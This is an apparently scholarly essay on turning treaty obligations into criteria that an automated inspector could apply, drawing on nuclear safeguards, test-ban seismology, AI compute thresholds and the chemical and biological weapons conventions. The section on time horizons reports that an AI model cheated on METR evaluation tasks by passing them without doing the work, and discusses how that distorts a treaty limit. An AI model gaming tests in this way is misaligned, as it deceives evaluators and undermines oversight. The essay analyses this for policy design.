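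Sending the directive to the party is technically the easiest step, but it could also help dishonest operators. Casey and Niblett count it as an advantage that the parties can query the machine for the directive it would issue in any hypothetical situation. An honest operator could use this to check its plans, but a dishonest one could try thousands of variations until one passed.

The paper's best argument for using the software between rivals is that it commits them to outcomes in advance. It compares the software to a stack of sealed envelopes, each marked with the situation in which to open it. A judge who fills a gap in a contract may be swayed by a view of who ought to win, but the software's answers already exist when the contract takes effect. Software that keeps learning weakens this commitment, since it may treat the same conduct differently next year. The paper argues that the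 outcome is still predetermined if what the software has learned counts as part of the situation. That is true, but it doesn't help a party that cannot foresee what the software will learn. Rivals could freeze the software, but it would then lose much of its ability to adapt.

The remaining question is whether anyone would consent to terms they have not seen. Casey and Niblett answer that people already do, when they sign contracts hundreds of pages long or accept a vague clause and whatever a judge later decides it means. This is a fair reply for companies, but their contracts still depend on courts for enforcement, and rival states often have no court that both would obey.

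Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, object to the whole project. They argue that law governs through general rules, and that officials must be able to give reasons for making and applying them. A stream of particular commands generated from patterns in data would be management rather than law, and the state would lose much of its responsibility for what it ordered. They admit that general rules are somewhat arbitrary too, since the line a rule draws could often be drawn elsewhere just as well. They are mainly concerned with citizens, but part of their objection also applies to treaties. A government that accuses a rival of a breach has to defend the accusation to its own public and its allies, which is hard if a machine composed the command for that one occasion.

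Casey and Niblett themselves acknowledge "well-grounded skepticism" about micro-directives in public law. Between rivals, they look most usable for narrow technical tasks. The parties might agree, for example, that an inspection must have a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation that affects 1 per cent of records, and let software calculate how many extra samples to take when some are unreadable. Judging whether human supervision is "adequate" cannot yet be reduced to a technical task of this kind.

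### Why drafting cannot finish the job

Parties who choose a fixed rule cannot draft it to settle every case, for a reason Friedrich Waismann explained in his 1945 essay "Verifiability". Suppose a substance looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. Past use of the word "gold" does not settle whether the substance is gold, although until then the word was not vague. Waismann called this problem open texture. He thought that more precise rules could cure vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can list in advance everything that might turn out to be true of a thing. He contrasted terms like "gold" with mathematical terms, which can be defined completely.

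A program can fully check the condition "the log shows a review at least every 24 hours" against the recorded data, but it can't determine whether each entry reflects what the rule means by a review. For example, if an AI system reads the logs and a person signs its summary, the program will accept the signature even though it is unclear whether an operator has reviewed the logs.

Hart argued that rules are uncertain in some cases because the people who make them face two limits. They cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and they have not weighed aims that they never expected to conflict, as when a child brings a toy car into a park that bans vehicles. Rules of interpretation cannot remove this uncertainty, since they also use general words that need interpreting. The better predictions behind micro-directives could reduce the ignorance of facts, but they would not tell the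 parties how to weigh two aims they had never compared.

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) is about rules that produce bad results even when their words are clear. In one example, a restaurant owner puts up a sign banning dogs after an unruly dog bothers customers. Like the weighing plate, the sign is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, since it keeps out quiet dogs but not noisy people. If the staff ignored the sign whenever it failed to serve its purpose, they would be applying the purpose, and the sign would have no effect on their decisions.

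Schauer accepts that rules will sometimes produce bad results. He thinks they can still be worth having, partly because they limit the power of the people who apply them. For rival states, this is a stronger reason to choose rules than any saving in cost, since neither wants the other to decide a treaty's purpose.

### What a standard keeps

An open standard can cover methods that nobody had invented when the parties signed. "Adequate human supervision" could extend to new monitoring tools, much as "comercio" in an 1858 treaty came to include tourism on the San Juan river. A fixed rule that requires logs would need an amendment to cover those tools, and the party that benefits from the gap would have to consent.

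The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave another defence of standards in a 2010 essay on the "occasional virtues of fog". She argued that a duty to act fairly or in good faith can make people deliberate about what they owe one another, whereas a precise rule would let them comply without deliberating. An operator under the standard has to ask whether its supervision works. Shiffrin was writing about citizens in a democracy, not about states, but the engineers and officials who carry out a treaty can deliberate too. An automated inspector might undo this benefit, because operators could focus on passing its checks instead of asking what is adequate.

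Standards can also be harder to evade, because a party cannot design its conduct to fall just inside an unpublished limit. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) analyses a related effect that arises when a state finds enforcement too costly and lets violations go. If the state fails to enforce a clear rule, the regulated parties learn that the state is weak and that they can break the law to some extent with impunity. Failure to enforce a standard is a less clear sign of weakness, because the conduct might have been lawful, so uncertain parties may continue to comply. In a treaty, the same ambiguity also makes it harder for an honest party to tell whether its rival is cheating.

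A standard may not stay open for long once a machine applies it. If a model always passes sites that review their logs twice a day, operators will treat two reviews a day as the rule, even though no government agreed to it. Courts develop similar sub-rules when they apply standards, and the US Supreme Court has sometimes forbidden lower courts to do so. Coenen warns in *Rules Against Rulification* that such bans can stop a standard from developing. It would probably be better to let the sub-rules form, then publish them and ask the parties to approve or reject each one.

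### Standards between rivals

Rivals tend to read open terms in their own favour. Russia and the United States did this even with an INF Treaty definition that looked precise, when they disagreed over whether it covered armed drones. An open term such as "adequate" would give both sides more room to do the same.

Courts can limit such disagreements within a country, though the results are uneven. In *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, Bernstein (2025) argues that the US Supreme Court's broad standards often produce inconsistent and unworkable outcomes in lower courts. Rival states usually lack the shared legal tradition that those courts have, and a superior court that can correct them.

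Automation offers a partial solution, because both states could accept one model and one set of instructions. They would then get a single answer, but they would argue instead about which model to use and how to word the instructions. Researchers have begun to compare models such as GPT-5 with human judges, but a model's resemblance to an American judge would not persuade China to accept it. If each state used its own model, the two might disagree in exactly the cases that matter. Under a procedure like Cankaya's, which releases results only when both checks agree, those cases would produce no result.

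For rivals, a rule is usually the better starting point, even if it is somewhat crude. But if the only available rule would be so easy to evade that it restrained nobody, a standard may be better, even if it causes arguments.

### Forms that mix the two

Drafters have long combined rules and standards, and several of their devices suit a criterion that can return "undetermined".

A standard with listed examples keeps the general term and attaches typical cases to it. Under the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment, and an annex lists terms that may be unfair. Because the annex is only indicative, a program that returned "violation" for every listed term would be over-inclusive. Parties who want a machine to use their list should say whether a match is conclusive.

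With a rebuttable presumption, a measurable fact counts as proof until the party concerned shows otherwise. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes a set amount, but lets the developer argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. In the data-centre example, a gap of more than 24 hours in the log could raise a presumption of inadequate supervision. The machine would return "undetermined", notify the operator, and change the result to "violation" if the operator did not answer by a deadline. Someone must judge any rebuttal. A presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence, which is sensible unless that party could rebut it only by revealing a secret.

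A safe harbour makes conduct lawful if it meets set conditions and leaves all other conduct to the standard. American copyright law, for instance, protects a website from damages over its users' uploads if, among other conditions, it removes infringing material "expeditiously" after a proper notice. "Expeditiously" is itself a standard, so a machine could not apply this safe harbour unaided. A safe harbour that required named staff to review logs twice a day would be easier for a machine to apply. The machine would return "no violation" for a site that met the conditions and "undetermined" for any other. A cheat will try to qualify for the safe harbour, so its conditions should be narrow and difficult to fake.

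A purpose-based backstop supplements a fixed limit with a ban on arrangements that respect the limit but defeat its purpose. The United Kingdom adopted such a backstop for tax in 2013. It applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it. An automated inspector could enforce the limit and refer suspicious patterns, such as a site whose reviews always last four seconds, to a similar panel. The backstop discourages evasion, but passing the automated check would no longer guarantee that the conduct was lawful. Rivals that lack a shared court would also need a panel that both trust to do part of what a court would do.

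All of these devices send some cases to people, and the share has to be tiny. If there were two million cases a day and one in 1,000 came back "undetermined", people would have to review 2,000 a day. At 500 dollars each, that would cost a million dollars a day, as much as the extra cost of negotiating the rule. At one in 100,000, they would review 20 cases a day, at a cost of 10,000 dollars. Checking only a sample of records would reduce the load further.

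| Form | What the machine can return unaided | When it suits an automated inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | Violation or no violation | Cases are frequent, trust is low and the limit is hard to evade |
| Open standard | Undetermined, unless the parties accept a model's judgement | Cases are few and varied, and the parties share a body that can decide them |
| Standard with listed examples | A definite result for listed cases, if the list is conclusive | The parties agree on typical cases but not on a definition |
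| Rebuttable presumption | Undetermined, then violation if no answer comes in time | One party has the evidence and can disclose it safely |
| Safe harbour | No violation inside it, undetermined outside | Most conduct is routine and plainly lawful |
| Rule with a purpose-based backstop | Violation beyond the limit; within it, no violation, or undetermined if a pattern looks suspicious | The parties expect evasion and trust a panel to judge it |
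| Micro-directive | Violation if a party departs from the directive | The parties share a measurable objective and have frozen the software |

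## Replacing an obligation with a number

Bright-line rules, safe harbours and presumptions usually need a number, but the obligations behind them often contain none. Suppose a town forbids "unreasonable noise" at night and wants a machine to enforce the rule. Someone has to take five steps to replace that phrase with a number.

1. Name what the obligation protects. Here it is mostly the neighbours' sleep.
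2. Choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. The town chooses sound level in decibels, although a dripping tap can keep people awake when a louder fan would not.
3. Set the limit, say 40 decibels.
4. State the measuring method. A meter at the bedroom window and a meter at the garden fence give different readings, and an hourly average hides a single shout.
5. Decide what happens near the line. If the meter is accurate only to within 2 decibels, a reading of 41 does not show that the noise exceeded 40.

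For the last step, let L be the limit, m the reading, and u the most by which the instrument can be wrong in either direction. A cautious criterion returns

violation if m > L + u,
no violation if m ≤ L − u,
undetermined otherwise.

Without the middle band, either the noisy household or its neighbours bear the cost of the meter's errors.

Negotiators tend to argue most about the limit, but in nuclear inspections, nuclear test bans and AI regulation, much of the trouble has come from the other four steps.

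### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and agree to safeguards, which are checks on their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The model for safeguards agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The technical objective is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of that material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection, but the document gives no number for "timely" or "significant".

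According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of experts identified four terms that needed numbers: how much material is significant, how soon detection is timely, how likely detection should be, and how often inspectors may raise a false alarm. In 1977 the group proposed values for them as "provisional guidelines".

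The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The amount allows for manufacturing losses. For timeliness, the experts started from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the detection goals that inspectors worked to.

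| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting a sudden diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
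| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals in the table already lose some of the meaning of "timely". A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have finished components about three weeks before the one-month goal required detection. The conversion estimate leaves out transport and final assembly, which would add time, but the goal is still hard to call timely for metal.

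From the late 1980s the agency turned these numbers into the Safeguards Criteria, a checklist for each type of facility. The criteria set how often inspectors should visit and how much they should check, with detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent depending on the material and the purpose of the visit.

A simple case shows how the numbers determine the work. Imagine a store with 200 sealed containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium. A state that wants a significant quantity must empty eight. If inspectors open n containers at random, the chance that they miss all eight empty ones is about

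(1 − n/200)^8.

For a 90 per cent chance of detection, this must equal 0.1, so n is about 50. A 50 per cent chance requires 17 containers and a 20 per cent chance requires six. A 90 per cent chance would require about 88 containers if the significant quantity were 4 kg, and 180 if it were 1 kg.

Both of those smaller figures have had supporters. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, according to Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025). In 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, called for an eightfold cut in the agency's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which it considered technically wrong. Moore argues that the agency is unlikely to change its values because it is chronically short of money, and halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections. Inspection costs therefore help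 keep the figure where it is, although it is supposed to reflect how much plutonium a bomb requires.

The limit at 20 per cent enrichment causes a different problem, because the criteria change sharply there even though the material is physically almost the same on either side. A plant holding 125 kg of fresh uranium at exactly 20 per cent has one significant quantity, and the goal is to detect its loss within a month. At 19.9 per cent, the same 125 kg is only a third of a significant quantity, and the goal is to detect its loss within a year.

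An encoder could easily mistake these figures for legal thresholds. Eight kilograms is a goal for planning inspections, and diverting even a small amount to a weapon breaks the agreement. A program that returned "violation" only when 8 kg was missing would therefore change the obligation.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

Where the inspectors looked mattered more than the quantities. For about 20 years they mostly checked the material and facilities that states had declared, and in 1991 the world learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme elsewhere. Hans Blix, who then ran the agency, compared such inspections to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. Laura Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer from 1985 to 2013, recounts this history in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended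 Consequences*. She argues that the agreements had always covered undeclared material too, and that the narrower focus was only a habit. The case is an example of proxy failure, in which a measurement stops tracking what it stands in for. Declared plutonium stood in for all of a state's plutonium, and a perfect count of it would not have exposed Iraq.

The IAEA's secretariat began to assess each state as a whole, and in 2004 it named this approach the state-level concept. As the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) explains, staff list every technically plausible route by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, rank the routes, and choose inspections that would reveal activity along them. If a state has only a reactor, one route is to send used fuel to a secret plant that extracts plutonium. To detect this, inspectors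 might take environmental samples at research institutes as well as checking the fuel.

This could also save effort. In Rockwood's example, inspectors could visit a power reactor once a year instead of four times if the agency is satisfied that the state has no secret extraction plant.

But the approach gives the secretariat more discretion. It takes six factors into account for each state:

- the type of agreement and what the agency has concluded so far
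- the state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
- the quality of the state's own system for tracking material
- which inspection measures the agency can use there
- how well the state cooperates
- the agency's past experience in the state

Russia began to object strongly in 2012, and some other states shared its concerns. Hibbs (2012), in *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, reported that an intervention at a board meeting in June shocked some people in the room. After dozens of conversations, he still could not say exactly what Russia wanted. Most of the people he asked thought the real cause was Russia's relations with the West, including its fear that findings based on intelligence could be used to justify American military action. The objections surprised Rockwood because Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement of its own and had supported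 the earlier reforms.

Russia later made its case publicly. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Berdennikov (2014) praised the old criteria as "by nature resistant to political or other extraneous considerations". Under those criteria, facilities of the same type had received the same treatment in every state with the same legal obligations. He warned that under the new approach, inspections could be used to pressure some countries and reward others for their loyalty.

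Berdennikov's detailed objections would apply to almost any inspector that has discretion. He argued that judgements about a state's cooperation and the agency's past experience there were the secretariat's opinions, whatever its reports called them, and that "related technical capabilities" could mean nearly anything. The secretariat could also use information from other governments and even private individuals, and he wanted it to disclose the source and defend the information before the agency's board. In the first section's notation, the dispute was partly about E, the set of evidence that a criterion may use. The old checklist had mostly limited E to what inspectors measured.

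The secretariat replied that it assessed the factors objectively and ignored politics. It also claimed authority to decide how to carry out safeguards, while Russia wanted the board to approve the concept. An 11-page report in 2013 did not satisfy the critics. A much longer report in 2014 included assurances that states would acquire no new obligations and that accounting for nuclear material would remain central. That September, the agency's General Conference called for close consultation with each state and for the state's agreement to practical arrangements for any inspection measures not already in place.

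The agency kept the concept, and by the end of 2018 it had tailored approaches for 130 states, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). Those states held 97 per cent of the nuclear material, which the agency still counted in significant quantities. The 2022 glossary calls the list of six factors "exhaustive", as Russia had asked, but the list still includes both factors that Berdennikov considered subjective.

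Russia may well have had political motives, but its argument is strong. A state that distrusts the secretariat can more easily check whether inspectors followed a fixed list than whether they judged its cooperation fairly. Rockwood's answer is also strong, because an inspector barred from looking beyond the list will probably miss another secret programme like Iraq's. The agency ended up combining the two approaches. Under its 2014 report, the criteria remained the main basis for checking declared sites in states where it had not yet concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. An automated inspector could take over much of that work, but assessing "the nature and scope of cooperation" would need a person's judgement or a further set of numbers.

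### 150 kilotons

In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit would make it harder to develop new high-yield warheads. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) describes how the negotiators finished the text in about three weeks and printed it on special treaty paper, with a blank space for the number, which Nixon and Brezhnev agreed on fairly quickly in Moscow. The Soviet weapons and defence ministries had pressed for a limit that would still allow fairly powerful explosions.

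The treaty's number was clear, but neither side could measure the other's yields directly. Seismologists had to infer them from distant earthquake recordings, using the relation

m = a + b log Y,

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, log is the logarithm to base 10, and a and b are constants that depend on the test site. Solving for the yield gives

Y = 10^((m − a)/b).

The constant a caused the dispute. Nevada, where the United States tested, lies above hot rock that absorbs much of the seismic signal. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that transmits the signal better. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, so a formula fitted to Nevada tests overestimates the yield of Soviet ones.

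Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine (1992) give a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the Soviet site. Murphy's 1981 formula for Nevada is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y. Near 150 kilotons that is almost the same as using a = 4.05 and b = 0.75, so the two sites differ by about 0.4 in a. The effect on the estimated yield is a factor of

10^(0.4/0.75) ≈ 3.4.

For a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.05, the Nevada constants give a yield of 464 kilotons, about three times the limit. Applied to the same seismogram, the constants for the Soviet site give 136 kilotons, which is legal.

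American officials knew about the difference and corrected for part of it, so the argument was over how much to correct. If the correction was only 0.1 too small, a legal test of 130 kilotons would look like one of 177. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous. Many seismologists outside the government thought the correction was too small. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, and press reports said this lowered its estimates by about a fifth. That is equivalent to changing a by only about 0.07.

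The treaty's protocol included a remedy. It required each side to share data about its test sites, including the yields of two past explosions in each distinct geological area, which the other side could have used to work out *a*. But the exchange was due only when both countries ratified the treaty, and the United States did not ratify it until 1990, largely because officials doubted that they could verify Soviet yields. The shared data might have reduced those doubts.

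In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union held a Joint Verification Experiment. Each exploded a bomb with a planned yield between 100 and 150 kilotons at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the yield there. The Americans used CORRTEX, which estimates yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole near the bomb as it spreads through the rock. Seismic stations also recorded both explosions.

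Seismologists could calculate *a* from a yield measured at close range and a magnitude measured from far away. The Soviet explosion had a magnitude of about 6.0. For yields between 100 and 150 kilotons and *b* = 0.75, *a* is roughly 4.4 to 4.5, well above the Nevada figure. The experiment therefore supported the seismologists who had wanted a larger correction. It couldn't prove the yield of any earlier test, since one explosion calibrates a formula only approximately. But the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had already found in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports no clear violation of any of the test ban treaties.

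The experiment did not settle which method to use. The United States continued to insist on CORRTEX, and a new protocol in 1990 allowed each side to take measurements on site when the other planned a test above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

The negotiators also recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. A limit on yield needs some such allowance because yield estimates are uncertain. Suppose a seismic method is accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to break the limit. If the inspector declares a violation only when the estimate exceeds 300 kilotons, false alarms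 become rare, but a 225-kiloton test would be missed about four times in five.

Officials claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within about 30 per cent. If that means a factor of 1.3, the inspector could declare a violation at 195 kilotons with the same low rate of false alarms, and would catch the 225-kiloton test about six times in seven. The better instrument tightens the limit in practice, although the number in the treaty stays the same.

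### Training compute

AI laws use numbers mostly to decide which developers have extra duties. In the EU's AI Act, the presumption about general-purpose models applies to those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. Crossing any of these thresholds is legal, but doing so brings duties such as reporting serious incidents. In California, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

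The thresholds protect the public from dangerous capabilities, and training compute stands in for capability. Compute is a reasonable choice because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that such runs can produce evidence before a model is finished and in use.

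The measuring method is less simple than it looks. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would use

6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is above the European threshold. With 15 trillion tokens the total would be 9 × 10^24, just below it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates with a margin of error of 30 per cent, so the true figure for that smaller run could be about 1.2 × 10^25 as well. The law also has to say which operations count. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains the finished model further. Without such a rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving work out of the main training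 run.

Even an exact count of training compute can rank a more capable model below a weaker one. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the generally more capable GPT-5 in August. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by expanding the later stages of training than by expanding the first. A treaty ceiling set between the two totals would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.

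Epoch's finding is an estimate because OpenAI does not publish these totals. Epoch also expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. The case shows only that a developer can sometimes gain capability while using less training compute, not that compute has stopped mattering.

Better algorithms weaken the proxy more steadily. In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with wide uncertainty. If that rate held, a developer could after t months reach the level that once required a total of C operations with only

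C × 2^(−t/8).

After two years, the compute required would be an eighth of the original amount. A limit of 10^26 operations would then allow models that would have needed 8 × 10^26 when the parties signed. Baker argues that a compute threshold should ideally change as algorithms improve, so that it still covers high-risk development.

Daley notes that training compute also misses any capability a model gains without a new training run, as can happen when its owner lets it use more computing power on each answer. He calls training compute a defensible target for now but not a permanent proxy. He also expects disputes over how to count the compute in a run that a developer has spread across several sites or companies.

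### One model, three time horizons

Since compute is only a proxy for capability, parties might prefer to test the model itself. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Two states could agree, for example, that neither would deploy a model with a time horizon above 24 hours.

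In June 2026, METR reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated by passing tasks without doing the work as intended. The model's time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| How the cheating is scored | Time horizon | Result under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | No violation |
| Between the two extremes | 71 hours | Violation |
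| As success | Over 270 hours | Violation |

Every row used the same model and the same answers. If a treaty gave the 24-hour limit but no scoring rule, whoever wrote the software would decide whether a model violated it. METR did not consider the figures robust.

The right scoring rule depends on the purpose of the limit. Counting a cheated task as a failure makes sense if the states want to know what useful work a model can do. But if they are worried about a model escaping human control, cheating on the test is part of what they fear, and counting it as a failure makes the model look safer. It would also give developers a bad incentive, because a model that cheated more often would get a lower time horizon and be easier to keep within the limit.

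The 24-hour limit is also beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR warned in May 2026 that the tasks were unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher results should probably count as "undetermined". The lower result is within range but still depends on the scoring rule. The states could add longer tasks, set a lower limit or choose another proxy, but they would need to do so before signing.

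### The case for crude numbers

Even a crude number can serve rivals better than vague words, because the other side can check it and there is less to argue about. The dispute over Soviet tests lasted for years, but much of it was about the size of one constant, and two explosions in 1988 produced evidence that both governments could use. Experiments could not have helped settle the dispute if the treaty had instead banned "destabilising" tests.

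Numbers also limit the inspector's discretion, which was the strongest part of Berdennikov's argument. A government that distrusts the IAEA can ask whether inspectors opened 50 containers, without having to accept their opinion of the government's honesty. Schauer defended rules on similar grounds. This limit matters more when the inspector is automated, because states may be unable to question its judgement.

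A crude number can make a rule more predictable even when experts think the number is wrong. The IAEA has treated 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity for decades despite the NRDC's objections, and states have been able to plan with that figure in mind. If each inspector had decided how much plutonium was significant, the arguments would probably have been worse and the inspections less predictable.

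But this defence works only while the number tracks what the parties care about. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is today, but 10^26 operations may produce a much more capable model by then. Limits on AI therefore need a way to change. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold, and from 2027 California's technology department is to recommend updates to the state's definitions each year. Two rival states have no such authority over them, so both would have to agree to any change. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement may present political objections as engineering requirements, and regular reviews of the number would give them repeated chances to do so.

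The states could reduce that risk by agreeing on a schedule when they sign. For example, a compute limit could halve every eight months unless both governments voted to keep it. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, this limit would become over-inclusive and catch harmless models, whereas a fixed limit would become under-inclusive with any further improvement. The schedule also shifts the burden of persuasion from the side that wants more safety to the side that wants more freedom.

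## Judging purpose when the same activity can be lawful or forbidden

A limit on quantity works when the quantity is what makes something dangerous. The danger of germs and poisons depends largely on what their owner plans to do with them, which no instrument can measure. For example, the fermenters that brewers use to grow yeast can also grow anthrax bacteria. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that early efforts to restrict biological weapons even considered controls on breweries.

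### The general purpose criterion

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids states from developing, producing, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". Article II of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty permits and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty permits protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, military uses that do not rely on poisoning people, and peaceful purposes such as farming and medicine.

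Lawyers call this kind of test a general purpose criterion, because it bans things according to their purpose, not their identity. For a chemical of type a, in quantity q, held for purpose p, the CWC's version is

weapon(a, q, p) = ¬[permitted(p) ∧ fits(a, q, p)],

where ¬ means "not".

A plain list of banned agents would be easier to encode, but it would ban many dangerous substances that are also useful. Doctors inject botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat muscle spasms, and water companies use chlorine, which armies released as a weapon in the First World War. A list would also miss agents that do not exist yet. In August 2026 Lewis described how American researchers had used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. No earlier list could have named them, but Article I would cover any such virus that a state made as a weapon.

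The criterion therefore covers unforeseen agents better than a list does, but someone has to find evidence of purpose. The words "types and in quantities" help, because an inspector can compare what a state holds with what its stated purpose requires. In 1995 UN inspectors were investigating some 39 tonnes of growth medium, used to grow bacteria, that Iraq had imported in the late 1980s. Iraq said it was for diagnosing disease in hospitals, but the hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted almost two centuries. That July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. Most discrepancies will be much smaller, and an honest laboratory can also buy too much.

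The BWC has neither lists nor numbers, and some of its members would like them. In 2022 Russia proposed a binding protocol with lists of microorganisms, toxins and equipment. At a meeting of the treaty's members in December 2025, Cuba suggested that a planned scientific body should review any list of pathogens, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Inspectors can use such lists to decide where to look, as they do under the chemical treaty, without the lists changing what is forbidden.

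### Lists and quantities in the chemical treaty

The CWC's negotiators kept the general purpose criterion as the definition of a weapon and added three lists of chemicals, called schedules. States declare sites that handle the listed chemicals above certain amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, can inspect many of these sites.

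| Group | Examples | Main quantity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | No state may hold more than one tonne in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and can also become mustard gas | States declare sites that make, process or use more than 1 kg, 100 kg or one tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
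| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | States declare sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | States declare sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year |

A machine could apply a few of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules without human help. A state that holds two tonnes of sarin is in violation whatever its purpose, and so is one that fails to declare a site above a threshold. But most of the thresholds only determine who has to report. A program that treated them as the ban itself would miss a factory that uses 900 kg of thiodiglycol a year, too little to require a declaration, and illegally turns some of it into mustard gas. It would also flag a plastics company that lawfully makes thousands of tonnes of phosgene.

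The schedules have omitted chemicals that were used as weapons. Chlorine is not on any of them, but OPCW investigators could still find that Syrian government forces had used it as a weapon. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, were not added to Schedule 1 until 2020. Before then, a program that checked only the schedules would have missed them, although the treaty had always forbidden them as weapons.

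### Whaling for research

The fullest judicial treatment of a purpose test is in a whaling case that Australia brought against Japan in 2010. Members of the 1946 whaling convention stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, but Article VIII lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government also sets the number of whales and the conditions, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2014) explains. In 2005 Japan began the JARPA II programme in the Southern Ocean, with yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, and it sold the meat. Australia argued that Japan was disguising commercial whaling as science.

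In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice read the exemption for scientific whaling as two requirements. The programme must involve scientific research, and the killing must be "for purposes of" that research. The Court therefore did not let Japan alone decide what its programme was for, which would have left the exemption without a limit. It also avoided doing the scientists' job of deciding what counts as good science. The Court did not have to define research at all, although an expert called by Australia had offered it four criteria.

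To decide whether the killing was "for purposes of" research, the Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. In 2012 the head of Japan's fisheries agency had told parliament that the programme was needed for a stable supply of minke meat. The Court held that such motives among officials did not disqualify a research programme, but that the research aims alone had to justify the amount of killing. Selling the meat did not disqualify it either, because the convention requires whalers to process what they catch.

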